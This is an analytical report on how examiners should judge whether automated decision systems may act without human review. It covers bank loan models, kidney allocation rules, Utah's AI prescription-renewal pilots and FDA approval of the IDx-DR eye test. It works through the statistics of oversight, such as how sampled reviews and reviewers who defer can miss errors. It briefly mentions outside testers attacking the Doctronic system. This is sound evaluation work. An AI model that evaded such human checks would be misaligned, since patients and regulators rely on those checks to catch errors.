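The system's performance is the same in every row. The comparator should normally be whatever would happen if the examiner rejected the proposal. At this bank, loan officers would continue to work with the system, so that is the comparator, and the proposal would add 100 wrong decisions a year. A vendor could truthfully report that the system makes 37.5 percent fewer mistakes than officers working without it, but nobody at the bank is considering that alternative.

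If an agency has no system yet, the right comparison would be with people deciding alone, or with a nine-month queue if the agency cannot hire anyone. If a bank's system already decides alone and someone proposes adding officers, the comparison is with the system alone, and adding the officers has to result in fewer than the 500 mistakes it makes now.

Current practice can also be too low a standard. Michigan's human-reviewed fraud findings were wrong 44 percent of the time, and a system that got 40 percent wrong would be better but still unacceptable. A fixed target for the error rate would rule out such a system, and some approvals of devices and vehicles use one. But a strict target can keep a worse process in place. With a target of 3 percent, the bank would have to reject the system even if the only alternative were officers working alone, who get 8 percent wrong. It therefore makes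 sense to require the system to at least match current practice and to set a maximum error rate for any process.

Comparing the system with current practice also assumes that the bank has made a fair attempt at human review. Green mentions experiments in which results improved when people made a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. If the officers now see the recommendation first, the bank should try having them make a preliminary decision before it concludes that they add little.

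A reviewer who helps today may do harm after the system improves. If *e* is again the share of recommendations that are wrong, *d* the share of those that the officer corrects and *f* the share of correct ones that she reverses, the error rate of the two together is

*e* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

In the example, the officers correct 200 of the system's 500 mistakes and wrongly reverse 100 of its 9,500 correct recommendations, which leaves 400 mistakes. Suppose a new version gets only 1 percent wrong, and the officers correct and reverse recommendations at the same rates as before. They now correct 40 of its 100 mistakes but wrongly reverse about 104 of its 9,900 correct recommendations. That leaves about 164 mistakes, so the bank would do better without the officers, with only the system's 100. With these officers, review stops helping once the system's error rate falls below about 2.6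 percent. This probably partly explains why Vaccaro and colleagues found gains where people were better than the AI and losses where they were worse.

These calculations are valid only if the examiner counts the right things as mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe how judges in Virginia gave young defendants lighter sentences despite their high risk scores. A study that measured only reoffending would record much of that leniency as error, although the judges may have meant it as mercy. If the bank's policy lets officers make exceptions, the senior staff also have to judge those exceptions on their merits.

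### How much worse is acceptable

A trial only estimates error rates, so the examiner has to allow for chance. Let Δ be the system's error rate minus the comparator's. The trial gives a best estimate of Δ and a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the data. The system passes a test of *superiority*, meaning that it is judged better than the comparator, if the whole interval lies below zero. It passes a test of *non-inferiority*, meaning that it is judged at most slightly worse, if the whole interval lies below a margin *m*, which the examiner chooses as the largest acceptable increase in the error rate.

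Suppose the bank tests the system alone on 10,000 applications and officers using the system on another 10,000, and finds error rates of 5 and 4 percent respectively. The estimate of Δ is 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.6. If the margin is 2 points, the system is non-inferior, although the same trial shows that it is worse. "Non-inferior" means only that the loss is smaller than the examiner agreed to tolerate, so readers learn very little from a report that uses the term without giving the margin.

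A margin of 2 points would be far too wide here. The officers reduce the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, so even a 1-point margin gives up that whole improvement. A half-point margin would preserve at least half of it, and this system would fail to meet that margin.

The bank should have to say what the applicants or the public get in return for any loss. If the officers spend six minutes on each file, their review takes 1,000 hours a year and prevents a net 100 mistakes, or one for every ten hours of work. The bank might prevent more harm by having them use those hours to help refused applicants who dispute the decision. If it only wants to cut its wage bill, a margin is much harder to defend, because the shareholders keep the savings while the applicants bear the extra mistakes.

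Failing to find a difference does not show that the system passes this test. With only 500 applications on each side, the same error rates would give an interval from about −1.6 to 3.6 points. Because that interval includes zero, the bank could truthfully report "no significant difference", even though the data would also be consistent with a system that makes 360 more mistakes a year.

The examiner should fix the margin before seeing any results, because a bank that already knows its system is 1 point worse will find reasons to set the margin at 2. Small increases in error can also add up. If the bank replaces its system four times, and each version is half a point worse than the one before, the error rate rises from 4 to 6 percent without any version failing its test. Comparing every new version with the original process prevents this.

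### A group that does worse

An average can improve while decisions get worse for some of the people in it. Suppose 1,000 of the bank's applicants have short credit histories, many of them because they are young or arrived in the country recently. The invented totals from before might then break down like this:

| Wrong decisions | 9,000 applicants with long histories | 1,000 applicants with short histories | All |
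|---|---|---|---|
| Officers alone | 720 (8%) | 80 (8%) | 800 (8%) |
| System alone | 360 (4%) | 140 (14%) | 500 (5%) |
| Officers with the system | 315 (3.5%) | 85 (8.5%) | 400 (4%) |

The system's effect on mistakes differs between groups of applicants, which cannot be seen from the overall figures. Compared with officers alone, the system makes half as many mistakes for people with long histories but 75 percent more for people with short ones. Compared with the present process, more than half of the 100 additional mistakes would affect a tenth of the applicants.

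The examiner should therefore set a margin for each group that has reason to fear worse treatment, and should check wrong refusals separately because they hurt applicants most directly. Each small group needs its own large sample, or the intervals will be too wide to show whether the system stays within the margin. The groups should include those that human reviewers treat badly. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality before any AI gave them advice, so removing reviewers can reduce discrimination as well as increase it.

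### Letting the system decide only the clear cases

The bank can use partial automation, in which the system decides the cases it can settle with confidence and passes the rest to an officer.

Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, worked out such an arrangement for donated kidneys in the United States. The organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to compatible patients in a set order of priority. Many patients may refuse, and in 2023 nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys were never transplanted. The organisation can instead place a kidney out of sequence, which may keep it from being discarded but passes over patients with higher priority.

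The researchers' models estimate the probability *p* that a patient among the first 100 offers will accept. If the kidney stays in sequence and nobody among them accepts, the cost is 1. If it leaves the sequence unnecessarily, the cost is β. The expected costs are therefore 1 − *p* for keeping the order and β*p* for departing from it, and keeping the order is at least as good when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + β)

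The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes losing a usable kidney count as twice as bad as an unnecessary departure and puts the threshold at two thirds. A model recommends an action only if its 99 percent confidence interval for *p* lies entirely on one side of the threshold. Otherwise it abstains, because the true value of *p* might make the opposite action correct.

Researchers combined two models made of readable rules and tested them on past records of 21,574 kidneys. The models recommended the same action for 79.4 percent. For another 14.2 percent, one model recommended an action and the other abstained. The rules therefore resolved 93.5 percent of cases. The remaining 6.5 percent, where the models disagreed or both abstained, went to further review.

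The 93.5 percent figure is the share of cases the rules settled, not their accuracy. Suppose a rule covers 2,000 past kidneys, and patients accepted 75 percent of them early. The interval runs from about 72 to 77 percent, safely above two thirds, so the rule keeps every such kidney in sequence. It will still be wrong about one in four, because the better action for kidneys of this kind is clear even when it is uncertain whether patients will accept a particular one early. The combined rules performed much like a larger model whose predictions were right about 80 percent of the time.

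The study also did not test human review of the deferred kidneys. It used a more complex model in place of the expert, so we don't know how well people would have handled them. And the records show what patients and surgeons did, which was not always what they should have done. To address this, the researchers had an AI agent compare the rules with the medical literature and flag any that might repeat outdated practice, though they present that audit as exploratory.

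The bank would still need to measure how often its officers make mistakes on the applications that the system would pass to them. Suppose the system can settle 9,150 applications with confidence, gets 250 of them wrong, and passes the other 850 to officers. The whole process would make fewer mistakes than the present one, which makes 400, only if the officers got fewer than 150 of those 850 wrong, or about 18 percent. Their overall error rate of 8 percent does not show that they can do this, because it comes from a mixture of easy and hard applications, and they would now see only the hard ones.

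It also has to look at whose files those are. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, warn that uncertain predictions tend to cluster in groups that are rare in the data. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* of repayment is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the model's predicted chance of repayment is 0 or 100 percent, and 1 when it is 50 percent. If the bank refers every case with an entropy of 0.8 or more to an officer, it refers everyone whose predicted chance of repaying is between about 24 and 76 percent. That rule doesn't mention any group, but if it refers 450 of the 9,000 applicants with long credit histories and 400 of the 1,000 with short ones, applicants in the first group have a 5 percent chance of waiting for an officer and those in the second have a 40 percent chance.

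Sargeant and colleagues studied a slightly different arrangement, in which a person decides every case but sees no prediction when the model is uncertain. They argue that people whose cases get no prediction wait longer and receive less consistent decisions, and that if the split between the two groups follows a characteristic such as race, the arrangement risks unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. Their argument is legal rather than experimental, but it seems to apply more strongly when the AI system decides the other group's cases without a person.

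Being sent to an officer can also benefit an applicant. In the invented figures, the system alone decides wrongly for 14 percent of applicants with short credit histories, compared with 8.5 percent when officers use it. Many would gladly wait ten days for a lower risk of error. The examiner should compare both the mistakes and the waiting times of each group, and ask whether the bank could reduce the uncertainty itself, for example by accepting rent payments as evidence from people who have never had a loan.

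Sargeant and colleagues would rather show the reviewer the uncertain prediction with a warning than hide it. They consider this easier to defend legally, but they leave open whether it leads to better decisions. The bank can test this by giving officers half of the 850 files with the flagged prediction and half without it, then counting the mistakes in each group of applicants.

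## Removing human review in stages, and what the case counts prove

A bank can test its system on a year of past applications before letting it decide anything. Many institutions have no such records, or none that resemble the work the system will do. They can instead use a *staged release*, a permission that starts with a person reviewing every case and reduces that review step by step as the system reaches set results.

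Utah is trying this in medicine through a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a regulator suspends certain rules for a limited time so that a company can try a product under supervision. In the best-known pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025, although it is still titled a draft. The state's licensing regulator promises not to act against the company for letting software authorise renewals. This promise lasts twelve months and may be extended once.

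### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a retired miner in rural Utah takes metformin for diabetes and has four tablets left. His doctor has no free appointment for six weeks, so he opens Doctronic's website and pays the $4 fee.

A partner firm verifies the patient's identity. He photographs his pill bottle, and the software reads the drug and dose and matches the name on the label to his. It then queries Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If Surescripts lists a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician. Otherwise the system asks him whether the drug is working, whether he has side effects or allergies, what else he takes, whether he has been ill, and whether he has had any blood tests that were due. It applies clinical guidelines to his answers and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the case.

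The system may renew only the drugs on a list of about 190, which covers common conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. It may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. But the list in the agreement also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

The system must escalate a case when the information conflicts, the case is too complex, or the patient may have complications from the drug. The miner can ask for a physician at any point. His pharmacist, who can see that an AI system produced the renewal, can also send it to one of Doctronic's physicians.

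The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In Phase One, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. In Phase Two, physicians review the decisions for the next 1,000 patients after they have gone to the pharmacy. In Phase Three, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter and assess the whole system once a year.

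In Phase One, a person decides whether the miner gets his tablets, provided the physician reviews his case properly. In Phase Two, the miner may have taken some of the tablets before a physician opens his file, so the decision is solely automated. Institutional acceptance therefore takes effect at the 251st patient. The examiner's main question is what the first 250 cases can show.

Accounts differ on whether Doctronic's count of 250 covers all drugs together or restarts for each drug class. The agreement counts patients across all drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) described the same design in November. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 reviews before the system acts alone in all of them.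 Counting by class is also much safer, because if the first 250 patients across all drugs included only ten on blood thinners, physicians would have checked very few decisions about the most dangerous drugs on the list.

### Pass marks in three pilots

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the agreement, lists what the company will measure in each phase. Phase One covers the share of requests the AI approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase Two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and Phase Three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement calls these benchmarks but sets no number for any of them. As the agreement is worded, Doctronic leaves Phase One once it reaches 250 patients, even if physicians agreed with only 70 percent of the AI's decisions.

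The state can still impose further safeguards on the company, and it can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But using these powers depends on officials noticing a result and judging, after the fact, that it is poor.

Utah's later pilots have stricter terms. Legion Health uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. According to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce, its system must pass the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects. Physicians review its first 250 requests before they are sent and must agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99 percent.

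Nolla Health's system chooses a patient's first treatment for acne, which takes more judgment than repeating a treatment that a doctor chose. HealthDay (2026) reports that the system started on 5 October 2026 and can prescribe only eight creams and gels, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. To advance to the next stage, Nolla reportedly needs 95 percent agreement, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

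| Pilot | Physicians review before sending | Physicians review afterwards | Later checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, or 250 per drug class | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals monthly | No figure in the agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% monthly | Reportedly 95% |

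Written approval is a useful addition to a pass mark, because a company can reach a case count without anyone at the regulator reading the results. The state also requires it before two other new pilots reduce human oversight, including August AI's, which will renew prescriptions for long-term conditions. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same order of review in that pilot, with people checking renewals before they are sent at first, and after they are sent only in later phases.

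A smaller first stage makes sense for acne cream, since a wrong choice usually causes just some dry skin, but it would make much less sense for blood thinners.

### Doctronic's results so far

Doctronic's Utah pilot appears to have still been in Phase One in October 2026, with a physician reviewing every refill, so its results come from a system that had not yet acted alone. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) placed the pilot in that phase in April. Doctronic's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that doctors were still in the loop. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician approving every recommendation. Some early reports implied that this phase was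 already over. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote in January that the system was prescribing with "no doctor required".

About three months after the launch, the state's AI office published a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk in the cases where its physicians and the AI disagreed, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate".

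The results for the first five months came out in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 69 percent of the escalations appropriate and 31 percent overly cautious.

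For every 1,000 cases, these percentages give:

| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed or wanted more information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |

The same table yields several agreement rates. The rate is 91 percent for recommended renewals, 85 percent for all cases, and about 93.5 percent if overcaution is not counted as disagreement, on the grounds that the patient only had to wait for a physician. All three are legitimate, so a pass mark has to specify which one it uses. Utah's agreement with Doctronic at least requires the company to report agreement rates separately for accepted and denied requests.

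The most recent figures in Nonalgorithmic cover January to September 2026 and come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter at most. That is far below the 72 percent it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The 2,317 requests may include some from patients who gave up or whose identity or prescription the system could not verify, but the figures do not include the reason for the gap.

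Doctronic has publicly claimed 97 percent agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the figures for the state. Thirteen of the reviewed renewals raised safety concerns, and both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on each of them.

Those 13 cases could be consistent with the company's claim. If physicians reviewed 600 renewals and agreed with 97 percent, they disagreed with 18, which could include the 13 flagged cases. But 13 in 600 is 2.2 percent, which alone would break Legion's first limit of under 2 percent disagreement. If physicians reviewed fewer than 600, the share is higher. An agreement rate of 97 percent would also clearly fail, because it means 3 percent disagreement.

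The low volume may also explain why Doctronic stayed in Phase One for so long. It should have been able to reach a total of 250 patients by September, but 250 decisions in each of nine classes would take far more renewals than the AI had completed.

### The most that a clean run can rule out

Suppose physicians review Doctronic's first 250 cases and find no serious errors, defined here as renewals that could put the patient in hospital. The rate of serious errors could still be well above zero, because 250 cases may be too few for a rare error to turn up.

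Let *p* be the true rate of serious errors. The chance that one case has no such error is 1 − *p*. If the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row have none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would be rarer still. So we set

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides:

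*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which leaves

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no serious error | Serious error rates the run cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | Up to 3% |
| 250 (first stage at Doctronic and Legion) | Up to 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | Up to 0.6% |
| 1,250 (first two stages at Doctronic and Legion) | Up to 0.24% |
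| 30,000 | Up to 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even after a perfect first stage, Doctronic's system might make a serious error in one in every 84 renewals. Its true error rate is probably lower, because this is the highest rate consistent with the data, not an estimate. But the examiner has to decide whether one in 84 would be tolerable in the next stage, where nobody checks the renewal before the patient takes the drug.

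Ruling out an error rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without an error. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 600 requests in nine months, and at that pace it would need more than 37 years to reach that number. It would be unreasonable to require this of a pilot, but 1,250 reviewed patients are too few to establish that a system's error rate is below 1 in 10,000.

A single serious error raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, which is 1.9 percent at 250 cases. The rule also assumes that the system stays the same, but Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates and further training on clinical outcomes. If the company retrained the system after the 200th patient, only the last 50 cases would directly test the new version, and 50 cases without a serious error would rule out only error rates above roughly 6 percent. Small changes need not reset the count to zero,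 but someone has to decide which changes are large enough to do so.

The sampling in Phase Three adds evidence very slowly. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 renewals a month, and one in 1,000 contains a serious error. Physicians who read a random 10 percent would find an error about once every ten months, and in that time ten patients would have received one. At the volume of the first nine months, a 10 percent sample would be only six or seven renewals a month. The sample can reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but it is nearly useless for finding rare errors, so a programme that relies on it also needs another way to detect harm.

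### How often a weaker system passes

Legion's pass marks allow some disagreement, so the rule of three does not apply to them directly. To get more than 98 percent agreement on 250 requests, the system may have at most four disagreements, since five would make exactly 98 percent. If *q* is the true disagreement rate, the chance of passing is

*P*(pass) = Σ C(250, *k*) × *q*ᵏ × (1 − *q*)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4

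where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 250 cases are the disagreements. The second mark, more than 99 percent of 1,000, works the same way with at most nine disagreements.

| True agreement rate | Passes the first mark | Passes the second mark | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 97% | 13% | Almost never | Almost never |
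| 95% | 0.5% | Almost never | Almost never |

The first mark reliably stops bad systems. A system with the 91 percent agreement that Doctronic reported in May would pass about once in a million attempts. The mark is much less reliable for systems close to the required rate. A system whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 97 percent, which is too low, still has about one chance in eight of passing. One whose true rate is 99 percent fails about one time in nine.

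The second mark is far more selective because it covers four times as many cases, but it applies only after the system has begun to send prescriptions by itself. If a system that physicians agree with 97 percent of the time passes the first stage by chance, they will disagree with about 30 of its next 1,000 decisions, after the patients have received their drugs. Nolla's weekly review limits that delay, so a physician who objects can still stop most of a 90-day supply. Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for its review in Phase Two.

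Nolla's reported threshold is easier to pass. If it means at least 95 agreements among the first 100 patients, a system with a true agreement rate of 95 percent has about a 62 percent chance of passing, and one with a true rate of 90 percent has about a 6 percent chance.

These probabilities are for a single attempt. If a company may discard a failed run of 250 and start again, a 97 percent system has about an even chance of passing at least once in five tries. A pass mark needs a rule for what happens after a failed run. For instance, the company might have to explain each disagreement, change the system, and then pass on a larger number of cases.

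### Errors that the reviewer shares

All of this arithmetic treats the physician as always right. If she misses the same error as the AI, the two agree and the case counts as a success.

Let *d* again be the share of errors that the reviewer catches. She then finds an error in a share *p* × *d* of cases, and a clean run gives a bound of

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If the reviewer catches half of the serious errors, 250 cases in which she finds none rule out only serious error rates above 2.4 percent, rather than 1.2 percent. If she catches one in five, the bound is 6 percent. Missed errors also inflate the agreement rate. If 2 percent of renewals are unsafe and she catches half of them, she disagrees with 1 percent, and the company reports 99 percent agreement.

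Doctronic's reviewers may miss the AI's errors. They work for the company, and according to TechTarget, they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask the miner about a drug he bought last week, the physician reading his answers will not know about it either. If she also sees the AI's recommendation first, she may simply accept it.

Clinicians also disagree with each other, which makes a high pass mark harder to interpret. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the system's recommendations are not unusual. But if two careful physicians agree on only about nine renewals in ten, a system can reach 98 percent agreement only when the cases are unusually easy or the reviewers defer to it. A company that employs its own reviewers and needs 98 percent to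 advance clearly benefits if they defer.

Equal rates of disagreement can also include errors of very different severity. Two physicians might disagree about eight patients in 100 because one of them prefers to see more recent blood tests. The AI might also disagree with them about eight patients, including one who has been bleeding for a week. It therefore helps to rate each disagreement by the harm it could cause, as Doctronic has done, although a clinician outside the company should do the rating.

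The remedies for the bank's loan officers would take little effort here too. The physician can decide before she sees the AI's recommendation, and the state can plant fictitious patients in her queue to estimate *d*.

### The laboratory result that nobody saw

Even a careful reviewer can't find an error when the evidence is missing from the file. The miner's kidneys may have deteriorated since his last prescription, which could make his usual dose of metformin unsafe. If a blood test at his local clinic showed this in March but he has forgotten about it, the result won't be in the file, because Surescripts records only the drugs that pharmacies have dispensed. The AI would recommend renewal and the physician would agree. For errors like this *d* is zero, so even 30,000 clean cases would provide no evidence of how common they are.

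Researchers writing about the pilot in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they wrote. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) also pointed out that Doctronic's system cannot measure blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can.

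Utah's AI office largely accepts the point. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May compares a patient's medical record, which may contain laboratory results, vital signs and notes of recent visits, with the list of dispensed drugs in Surescripts. It concedes that the information missing from Surescripts matters most for long-term conditions, which are the ones Doctronic treats. The office considered requiring the system to obtain each patient's record, or have the patient speak to a physician, before any renewal. It recommended instead that Doctronic only suggest both steps, and that the patient may decline both and give a reason.

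Its case for the milder rule has some force. Many ordinary renewals get little attention, because a doctor covering for a colleague approves a queue of requests without looking at recent tests. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. By one estimate the office cites, about 22 percent of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, so a strict rule could leave some people without their drugs.

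But two of the office's reasons are weaker than they look. The office says the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memorandum names metformin among the drugs for which a kidney test is relevant, and metformin is on the list in the agreement. Levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, are also on the list, and Nonalgorithmic says both need blood tests for safe use. The office also relies on the physician who reviews every renewal in Phase One. That reason will no longer apply when Phase Two begins, so the state should reconsider the rule then.

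For some riskier drugs, the office proposed checks that don't depend on agreement. A patient on apixaban would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, get only 30 days' supply the first time, and see a physician after about 90 days with current laboratory results on file. A patient on the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. The state's slides list one drug as removed, while HealthDay reports two.

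Checking outcomes would also help. The state could ask 200 randomly chosen patients for permission to obtain their medical records three months after a renewal, and have a physician look for test results that should have stopped the renewal and for hospital visits that followed it. At present Doctronic must report any adverse outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient admitted to hospital has no particular reason to tell Doctronic, so the claim of no adverse events is weaker than it would be if someone had looked for them and found none.

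Follow-up could also show whether patients do better than they would have otherwise, which agreement cannot show. For the miner, the right comparison may be a hurried renewal by his own clinic or six weeks without tablets. The office acknowledged in its status report that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

### Escalation changes the sample

The rate at which physicians agree with the AI's renewal recommendations covers only cases where the AI recommended renewal, so a company can raise the rate by having the system escalate more cases.

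In every 1,000 cases, the system recommended 720 renewals, and physicians questioned 65 of them. Suppose Doctronic makes the system more cautious, so that it escalates the 100 least certain renewals to a physician, including 40 of the 65. (The 100 and the 40 are invented.) The system now recommends 620 renewals, physicians question 25 of them, and agreement rises from 91 to 96 percent. Patients are safer because a physician decides the doubtful cases, but the system's judgment has not improved, and it now handles fewer people.

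This becomes a problem if the company reverses the change after passing. A system that escalates 38 percent of cases is expensive because each escalation takes a physician's time, and patients dislike being told to wait. The company might lower the threshold in Phase Two so that the system escalates only 20 percent. The additional renewals it would then decide itself would be the doubtful ones, which the first stage never tested because a physician decided them all. The state's AI office expects to reduce overcaution eventually to improve access, though TechTarget quotes it as saying "we aren't rushing to see that happen". After any such reduction, the system should be treated as new for the added cases, and physicians should again review them before anything is sent.

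The examiner should therefore fix the escalation threshold at the start of each stage and report the escalation rate next to the agreement rate. A pass mark could cover both rates, for example by requiring 98 percent agreement while the system handles at least 60 percent of eligible requests.

The mix of patients can also change. People who try a new website in its first months may be younger or healthier than those who come later, and the office's memorandum lists this self-selection as a source of uncertainty. If a large insurer starts sending its elderly members to Doctronic in Phase Two, a clean record among the first 250 patients is weak evidence of how well the system will perform for them.

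### Testing rare dangers on purpose

Waiting for rare errors to turn up among real patients is slow, and somebody gets hurt when they do. The state can test for dangers it can name in advance by giving the system invented patients.

Suppose one request in 200 comes from a patient on a blood thinner who has signs of bleeding, and the system should escalate every one. Among the first 250 patients there would probably be one or two, which tests almost nothing. The state could instead have physicians write 500 simulated patients with signs of bleeding. Some would report black stools, some would mention a nosebleed only in passing, and some would deny any problem and then ask about bruises. If the system escalates all 500, the rule of three puts the share it misses below 0.6 percent. Since such patients make up only 0.5 percent of requests, the rate of missed bleeding across all requests is below

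0.006 × 0.005 = 0.00003

or about 1 in 33,000. Getting 500 such patients from real requests would have taken about 100,000 requests.

Testing with simulated patients works only if they resemble real ones, and only for dangers that somebody thought of. It also cannot show that the system is missing a blood test unless the physicians who write the cases include patients whose records would contradict what they tell the chatbot. The state has already had outsiders deliberately attack the system. They found potential vulnerabilities, though the AI office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Simulated patients who are merely forgetful or vague would be closer to everyday use than these attacks, and a company could repeat the tests after every update, before releasing the new version.

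## Approving medical devices, vehicles, weapons and AI agents to act alone

Utah wrote its own terms for each of its prescription pilots. Regulators of medical devices, vehicles and weapons have had longer to decide what evidence to require before a system may act alone, and their requirements differ greatly. Developers of general-purpose AI agents mostly judge their own products.

| System | Who applies | Who decides | What the applicant must show | Comparator | Limits of use |
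|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, an eye test | The manufacturer | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | It detects the disease accurately | Fixed targets, scored against expert graders | Adults with diabetes and no diagnosed retinopathy, one camera model |
| Self-driving car in Britain | The developer | The transport secretary | It drives itself safely and legally | A careful and competent human driver | The places and conditions in the authorisation |
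| US autonomous weapon | The part of the military that wants it | Three senior defence officials, at two points | Commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, and it works as intended | None | The area, time and other constraints that commanders set |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, an AI model | OpenAI | OpenAI | It stays within its authorisation and reports honestly | The company's own standard | No fixed task |

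### An eye test with no eye doctor

Suppose a bus driver with diabetes sees her family doctor for a routine check. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can threaten her sight before she notices anything wrong. She should have her eyes examined every year but has not had an exam for three years. A trained member of the practice staff takes two photographs of each retina and uploads them to the IDx-DR software, which gives one of two results (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). Either she has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye care professional, or she does not and should return in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, she gets no diagnosis.

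IDx-DR gives patients a diagnostic result from retinal images that no clinician has read. When the FDA authorised it in April 2018, it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty, according to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer had applied through the De Novo route, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. In its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, the FDA nevertheless rated the software a "major level of concern", its category for software whose failure could lead to death or serious injury.

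*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff et al., 2018) reports a trial of IDx-DR that enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the pictures for IDx-DR after standardised training, so the trial tested the whole process, including the staff, in the kind of clinic that would use it. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same eyes and a scan of each retina's layers, and graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin decided who had the disease.

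The researchers measured *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity*, the share of people without it whom the system clears. They set targets beforehand of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. These are the FDA's counts for the 819 participants who had both a result from the system and a grade from the reading centre:

| | Had the disease | Did not have it |
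|---|---|---|
| System flagged it | 173 | 65 |
| System cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

IDx-DR's sensitivity was 173/198, or 87.4 percent, and its specificity was 556/621, or 89.5 percent. Abràmoff and colleagues report 87.2 and 90.7 percent because they corrected for deliberately recruiting extra people at higher risk. Both sets of estimates exceed the targets. But the 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below 85 percent. The interval for specificity starts at 88.3 percent, well above its target. A reviewer who writes "sensitivity above 85 percent" into a permit should specify whether the estimate or the whole interval must exceed that figure, since IDx-DR would pass only if the requirement applied to the estimate.

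The figures also depend on the criteria used to grade the images. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded images from people with type 2 diabetes by two sets of criteria. IDx-DR's sensitivity was 91 percent by one set and 68 percent by the other, because the two sets have different thresholds between harmless and serious changes. A target of 85 percent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition of disease it uses.

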